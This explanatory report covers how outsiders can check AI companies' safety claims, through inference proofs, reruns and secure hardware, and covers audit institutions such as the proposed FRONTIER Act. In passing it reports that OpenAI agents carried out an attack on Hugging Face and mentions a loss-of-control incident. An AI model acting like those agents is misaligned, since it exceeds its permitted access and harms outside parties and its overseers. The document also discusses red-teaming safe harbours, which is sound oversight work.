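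Karvonen and colleagues therefore test whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors. The auditor feeds the recorded reply into the model and works out, at each position, which token the model would have chosen with the same seed. This is faster than generating a new reply, because the model can process many tokens at once, and it avoids the risk that one changed token could make the rest of the reply drift from the original. When the company has used the right model and settings, over 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

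The method needed only 300 tokens to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4-bit weights. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the auditor and the provider ran one Qwen model on different chips, the differences caused by the hardware partly hid a slight increase in the randomness of the replies.

Reruns can catch honest mistakes as well as cheating. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

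Companies can also use methods such as *TOPLOC* to record fingerprints of a model's activations as it works, which someone else can check later. Karvonen and colleagues developed a version that needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But a fingerprint shows only that the model's activations fit the text, so a dishonest company could write a reply by hand, run it through the model and record a valid fingerprint.

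Reruns and fingerprints both require the model's weights. These are easy to get for public models, and an auditor inside the company might be able to use secret ones. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer can't run these checks on a secret model, because they don't have the weights, the hidden instructions or the seed.

### Proofs that a particular model wrote a reply

A proof of inference lets an outsider check a model's calculation without repeating it or seeing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash. For each reply the outsider wants to check, the company produces a proof file from the weights, the prompt and the reply. The outsider's computer tests the proof against the commitment and accepts or rejects it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the outsider learns nothing about the weights beyond what the reply itself reveals.

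The proof can be much shorter than the calculation because of a property of polynomials, expressions such as x² + 3x. Two different straight lines cross at most once and, more generally, two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. To check whether two polynomials are the same, you can compare their values at one point picked at random from billions of billions. If the polynomials are different, the values will almost certainly differ. Proof systems turn the model's calculation into polynomials that match only if every step was correct, then test them at random points the company could not have predicted.

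Until recently this was too slow for large models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one earlier system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving each token of a 2,000-token reply separately would take about 18 days.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on November 2, 2026. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a public model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

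Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the time and data required. The company spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with no access to the weights can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The headline speed depends on proving 24 requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the speed falls to 17 tokens a second for a single request.

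An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of replies, because FlashProve can work from saved requests. Proving every reply would take 72 times as many chips, which no company is likely to buy. At 110 tokens a second, one chip could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes, plus setup. Proving one request in every 1,000 would add about 7 to 9% to a company's GPU time. The auditor would have to count any missing proof as a failure, since a company that had used a cheaper model would otherwise say the file was lost.

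### What FlashProve does and doesn't prove

Proofs like these could show whether the tested model is the one on sale, which is one of the doubts about the 98% claim. An evaluator could collect proofs during the test, and customers could later check that their replies came from the same committed weights. The proofs would not show that the model was safe or that the company had kept every run.

FlashProve doesn't yet go quite that far. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes its limits in detail, though Solberg has an interest in the comparison because Sable is a rival system. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the text so far. A company can have every token in a saved reply checked, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check whether the company drew random tokens fairly, and a reply that the company has cut short still passes. If a model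 answered a dangerous question after a polite first sentence, the company could present that sentence as the whole reply.

FlashProve also produces proofs for a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. The proofs need exact whole numbers, so the developers replaced Maverick's usual arithmetic with integer arithmetic. In tests on two sets of text, the integer version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A company would have to give customers the integer version or find a way to explain these mismatches. Song argues that this problem is fundamental, because an honest company running the ordinary model will sometimes be unable to produce a proof.

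The system itself could contain errors. Anthropic used Claude to help build it and wrote proofs of its main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. These are strong evidence that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match. The program that produces the system's own proofs isn't formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a correct checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

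Sable and FlashProve-Next each fix some of these problems but introduce others. Sable checks every token the model generates, the random draws and the point where the reply ends. It can handle 16,384 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 1,024. On a model with 32 billion parameters, it proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for about 6 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits public models, which don't need secrecy.

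FlashProve-Next, which is Song's own work and not Anthropic's, is meant to prove the model as companies actually run it. It allows for rounding errors and checks a random sample of the steps. The computer picks the sample by hashing the company's own commitment, so no auditor has to take part, but a cheating company can keep making small changes to the commitment until the sample misses the bad steps. If half the work is bad, each random check has a one in two chance of missing it, so 105 checks all miss it with probability 2^−105. If a company tried 2^64 times, its probability of success would still be only about 2^−41.

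These default settings catch a company only if at least half the work or half the tokens are bad, so a company could replace 49% of a reply's tokens and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take more than six times as many checks. The system is also at an early stage. Song's proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is several hundred times smaller than Maverick.

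### Secure hardware

Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory, so that even the person who runs the server can't normally read it. They can also show an outsider which program they have loaded, which is called attestation. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The outsider sends their secret data only if the hash matches that of the program they expected. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how such servers could protect both users' data and model weights.

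In an audit, the company could supply its encrypted weights and the evaluator could supply secret test questions. An agreed program would run the test and release only the score, without showing either side the other's input. This takes far less computation than a proof of inference because the chip does the ordinary calculation once.

The outsider has to trust the manufacturer instead of the company. The risks Song lists are the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and side-channel attacks, in which someone deduces secrets from clues such as timing or power use. He also notes that this approach doesn't cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

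Physical access is a particular problem for audits. Manufacturers design this technology mainly to protect customers from hackers and dishonest staff, but in an audit the company under suspicion may own the building and the server. In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to intercept data moving between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that let them forge attestations. An auditor could reduce this risk by having a third party house the servers, or by sealing them and inspecting the seals.

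Attestation also doesn't show that the data is genuine. If the company loads a safer model than the one it sells, the chip will still correctly report that the agreed program ran. The program should therefore hash the weights itself and compare the result with the company's public commitment.

### Tests on data the auditor can't copy

Remote-query systems let auditors study a company's data without receiving it. In rough outline, a company using PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, gives the auditor fake data in the same format as the real data. The auditor writes and tests a program using the fake data, then submits the program to the company. Someone at the company reads the program and, if they approve it, runs it on the real data and returns the result.

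OpenMined has tried this with real companies. In a pilot for the Christchurch Call, an initiative against violent extremism online, outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion without taking copies of users' data. In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) on a test that used secure hardware to hide a model from its evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the model's owner. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for a secret one.

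These pilots showed that the technology can work, but all the companies took part voluntarily, so the pilots are weak evidence of how it would perform against a company with something to hide. A test on GPT-2 is also little guide to the resources needed to test a model hundreds of times larger. Charnock and colleagues note that this kind of secure hardware still required everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

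The approval step protects users' privacy, but it also shows the company what the auditor is looking for and lets it refuse the auditor's programs. The auditor could agree in advance on the types of program the company must accept, or have a neutral organisation approve the programs instead.

Even approved results can reveal secrets when someone combines them. For example, if one query shows that 5,214 users asked about suicide, and another shows that 5,213 users other than Anna did, then Anna must have asked too. The system can limit the number of queries, or it can add a small random error to each answer, a technique called differential privacy. An error of a few dozen would hide Anna and barely change the total, but the system could not then give a useful count of the invented company's 31 missing answers.

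A remote query also covers only the data the company has connected. To check that no entries are missing, the program could rebuild the log's Merkle tree and compare the root with the one the company published earlier. If the roots matched, the auditor would know that the query had covered the whole committed log, without having read it.

No combination of these methods yet lets an auditor rule out serious deception by a company. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let an auditor do so. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and pilots to make them feasible. The table shows which doubt each method can remove today and what could still go wrong.

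| Method | Doubt it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree with a published root | Altered log | The entry was false from the start, or never reached the log |
| Numbered test plan, committed in advance | Omitted record, if the run was in the plan | Staff ran the test several times and committed only to the best version |
| Random reruns | Substituted model, and false entries if they are common | A few false entries escape, and someone needs the weights |
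| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Substituted model, without leaking the weights | The proof covers an integer version of the model, and possibly only one token |
| Secure hardware | Leaked secret, and substituted model if the program checks the weights' hash | The server's owner attacks the chip, or the manufacturer made a mistake |
| Remote queries | Leaked secret | The company connects incomplete data or rejects the query, or several answers together identify someone |

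## What rules and institutions would guarantee access?

Every technical check in the previous section needs the company's cooperation at some point, if only to publish a hash or run the auditor's program. Voluntary schemes, such as METR's place inside Anthropic, have the same weakness. In 2026, researchers, legislators and the head of Google DeepMind proposed more dependable rules. The proposals differ on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, who controls publication, and what happens if the company refuses.

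### When a firm picks and pays its own auditor

Some of the best evidence on the first two questions comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there needed a yearly environmental audit, and they chose and paid their own auditors from a list approved by the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system. Of the 473 plants in the trial, 240 stayed under the usual rules. For the other 233, picked at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

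Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so differences between auditors don't fully explain the result. Plants in the trial group also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

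The trial simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The bond market gives better evidence on payment alone. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds until 1974, then raised its ratings to match. The timing is hard to explain in other ways, although this was not an experiment.

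American accounting shows how far supervision can help when companies still pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such work, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors pick many risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but two decades of inspection have not eliminated poor work.

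These pressures could be harder to detect in AI audits. An engineer can repeat a dust measurement within days, but an AI auditor's verdict often depends on judgement, so two honest auditors could disagree.

### Levels of assurance and levels of access

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to state how much confidence each audit can support, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

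AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper's near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, which requires more nonpublic information and less reliance on the company's statements, and also covers risks from the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At these levels, auditors would rely even less on the company's word, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception.

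The paper proposes that an auditor's access grow with the level of assurance. The forms of access it lists include model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews, and information about how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic withdrew the division of computing power from METR's assessment midway. The paper also proposes that an audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change.

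To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for them to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also urges work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies, and the evidence from Gujarat supports such changes. It relies partly on customers and insurers to encourage audits. For example, a government could refuse to buy AI for health or defence from an unaudited company.

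Charnock and colleagues deal with a narrower question, which is what an evaluator needs in order to test one model for dangerous abilities. They propose three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with significantly greater abilities |
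| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release that depends on the test results |

The EU's Code of Practice entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The three access levels are meant to match the code's different standards. An evaluator could then complain that it had received AL1 when the model required AL2, which is much easier to judge than a complaint that its access was not "appropriate". But someone still has to decide whether a release is a minor update, and the company has an interest in the answer.

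Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access creates risks. For instance, evaluators can work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. The paper recommends precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and records of every file an evaluator opens. Evaluators could also run some grey- and white-box tests through an interface that doesn't give them the weights. Because staff time can be a constraint, the paper suggests that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation.

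The two scales measure different things. An evaluator with AL3 access to a model might not know whether the company's staff monitor its internal use, so the resulting audit could fall short of AAL-2.

### The FRONTIER Act

Neither scale requires a company to give outsiders access. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would require this of the largest developers. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

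The bill would require two kinds of outside examination. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would need a yearly audit if they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, including risks from the company's internal use. About five companies would fall in this tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute.

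Verifiers could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems as far as "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The company could impose only security rules that were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to report any significant limit on its access. In the yearly audits, companies would have more freedom to restrict note-taking and copying.

**Publication.** A verifier would report at least every six months to the company and a new under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the company could not soften the report before the government saw it. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and would have to describe and justify the redactions. Federal or state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to review any redactions they thought excessive, whereas readers of METR's reports have no such remedy.

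A company in the top tier that denied access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, because each day of refusal would count as a new violation. A year's refusal could therefore cost $365 million, or 1.8% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU's maximum is 3%. A court could also order the company to comply.

If the invented company were in the top tier, its verifier could ask for all 1,000 runs behind the 98% figure, as long as they were relevant to catastrophic risk. But the 31 discarded answers might be gone, because the bill's auditing provisions don't require companies to keep raw test results that no verifier has used. Companies would only have to keep each assessment report and its supporting material, for five years. Germer (2026) similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without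 records made at the time and truly independent verification.

The bill's biggest weakness is that each company would choose its own verifier. The company would presumably pay the verifier too, since the verification section provides no other source of funds. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, sees competition between verifiers as a strength, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Developers probably would avoid such verifiers, but they might also avoid those known to be strict. Gujarat's auditors competed for business and had official approval, and they still passed most of the plants that broke the limit.

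The bill has some protection against this. Verifiers would have to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, and a federal watchdog would report on the market every year. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act. The under secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements, but would not have to. But verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing their licence.

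Congress could strengthen the bill by having the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on large developers. The Commerce Department would already collect a fee from these developers to run a public register, so it could collect the levy too. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there may be only a few qualified verifiers, and a new team needs time to learn how a company works. Terms of several years would reduce how often a new team has to do that.

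### Supporters, critics and present status

The bill has unusually broad support. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called an earlier draft "net-negative" but this version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, also welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. In September OpenAI backed parts of the bill, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Industry has been less welcoming in the past, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime."

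Much of the criticism concerns state laws. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the bill would override state rules immediately, but the market for verifiers will take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports this. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed. Even without delays, some assessments might not start until 18 months after the bill became law.

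It is less clear which state laws would be preempted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that states could not impose "new" obligations on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. But it also lists two laws already passed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as examples of what the preemption targets.

ARI also criticises the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The bill lets members of the public report serious incidents in confidence, and an employee could use that channel, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill drops the earlier draft's protection against being fired for doing so. After OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, the loss of that protection could matter a great deal to verifiers who depend on staff being frank. The post also complains that the bill gives the new under secretary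 no money, and the title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* echoes that concern.

King identifies a loophole in the thresholds. A company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that spent $10 billion on research but sold nothing would need neither an audit nor a verifier. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

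The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

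### An industry body modelled on FINRA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to test the most capable models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

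The leading AI companies would pay for the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

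Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised the idea. The obvious objection is that the industry would police itself, since companies would fund the body and, as SiliconANGLE reports, the private sector would provide most of its computing equipment and technical staff.

FINRA's record doesn't settle the matter. Its own 2009 review found that it had missed chances to expose a fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford. But the SEC, a government agency, also missed chances to expose that fraud, and it failed to catch Bernard Madoff despite detailed warnings.

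Joint funding avoids one problem with the FRONTIER Act. A broker has to pay FINRA regardless of what its examiners find, and can't replace them with friendlier ones. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to be members, and FINRA can demand their records and expel those who refuse. A voluntary AI body would have none of this power. It would also have far fewer members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them, but if five AI companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget. A compulsory levy would help, as would a board on which the companies couldn't outvote the other members.

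Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power from the first day to block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). That power would give companies a strong reason to cooperate before a launch. But if the agency checked models only before release, it could act too late, because trouble can start much earlier in development, as Apollo Research pointed out.

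### A crash investigator and a government laboratory

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airliner crashes in the United States and can subpoena evidence. It can concentrate on causes because it doesn't regulate airlines or aircraft makers, and courts can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help, but it decides who takes part, and its own staff write the analysis.

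A similar board for AI could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI's agreement. With subpoena power, it could have demanded all the surviving records at once, asked a court to enforce its demands, and looked at what happened before June 26. It might also have insisted on a controlled rerun of the deactivated model.

*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the FRONTIER Act needs an investigative board established by law. The bill requires companies to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt, but, according to the post, nothing in it would let the government subpoena documents to find out more. The post uses the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, to show what can happen to a board without a law behind it. In 2024 the board published a thorough investigation of a break-in at Microsoft,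 but it had no subpoena power, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of telephone networks.

A board would also need rules requiring companies to keep records. Airliners must carry flight recorders, but no US law requires an AI company to keep every agent's transcript. And because a board acts only after an accident, it would not check routine claims such as the 98% figure.

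The US government already has an AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set it up in June 2025 in place of the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it may be reluctant to publish a finding that foreign regulators could use against an American company, because Lutnick gave it the job of helping to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It also tests American companies' unreleased models by agreement, so a company can decline.

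According to King, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029. The introduced bill leaves CAISI out, but King thinks Congress should still fund it to develop testing methods that others could use. This work would make good use of CAISI's expertise and affect its independence less than judging particular companies would. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would face some of the same pressures as CAISI, because the Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business and its secretary would appoint the under secretary.

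| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | Publication | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private audits with assurance levels | The company, within standard terms | Unsettled | Grows with the level | Full report to the board, redacted version to the public | Auditor assumes the worst, and customers or insurers may object |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | The company, from a licensed list | Presumably the company | Records, staff and systems | Company redacts, and the government can review | Up to $1 million a day |
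| Hassabis's standards body | The body | AI companies jointly | Models before release | Depends on the body's rules | No penalty while sharing is voluntary |
| Accident board like the NTSB | The board | Taxpayers | Evidence about the accident | The board | Court enforces the subpoena |
| CAISI | The government | Taxpayers | What companies agree to | The government | No penalty |

### A safe harbour for researchers without a contract

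None of these institutions would help a researcher who just wants to test a product. A company might close the account of anyone who sent its model 200 dangerous prompts to check the refusal rate. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what researchers try to do when they test those measures. Companies' terms also commonly ban reverse engineering and automated collection of outputs. Researchers may worry about being sued under US laws against hacking and breaking digital locks.

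In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. The legal promise was not to sue people for good-faith safety research if they followed rules such as reporting flaws responsibly and protecting users' privacy. The technical promise was not to suspend their accounts for that research. Since a company might label its critics as abusers, the paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that suspended researchers could have a fair appeal. Several hundred people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

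Many companies already protected people who reported ordinary software bugs, but this protection often excluded research into how a model behaves. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its protection to some "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. Companies also run schemes that reward people who get past their safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 competitions on biological risks offered up to $25,000, but entrants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the schemes do little for someone who wants to publish. The broadest commitment is still in the EU's Code of Practice, which includes a promise not to retaliate against good-faith evaluators.

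Governments have done less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law on digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. That reasoning supports the paper's request that companies promise not to suspend researchers' accounts, as well as not to sue them.

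The strongest argument against a safe harbour is that criminals could pose as researchers. Advance approval would deal with most of that risk, and a company could still block a dangerous answer without banning the person who asked for it. Companies would also give up very little secrecy, because a safe harbour covers only what customers can already reach.
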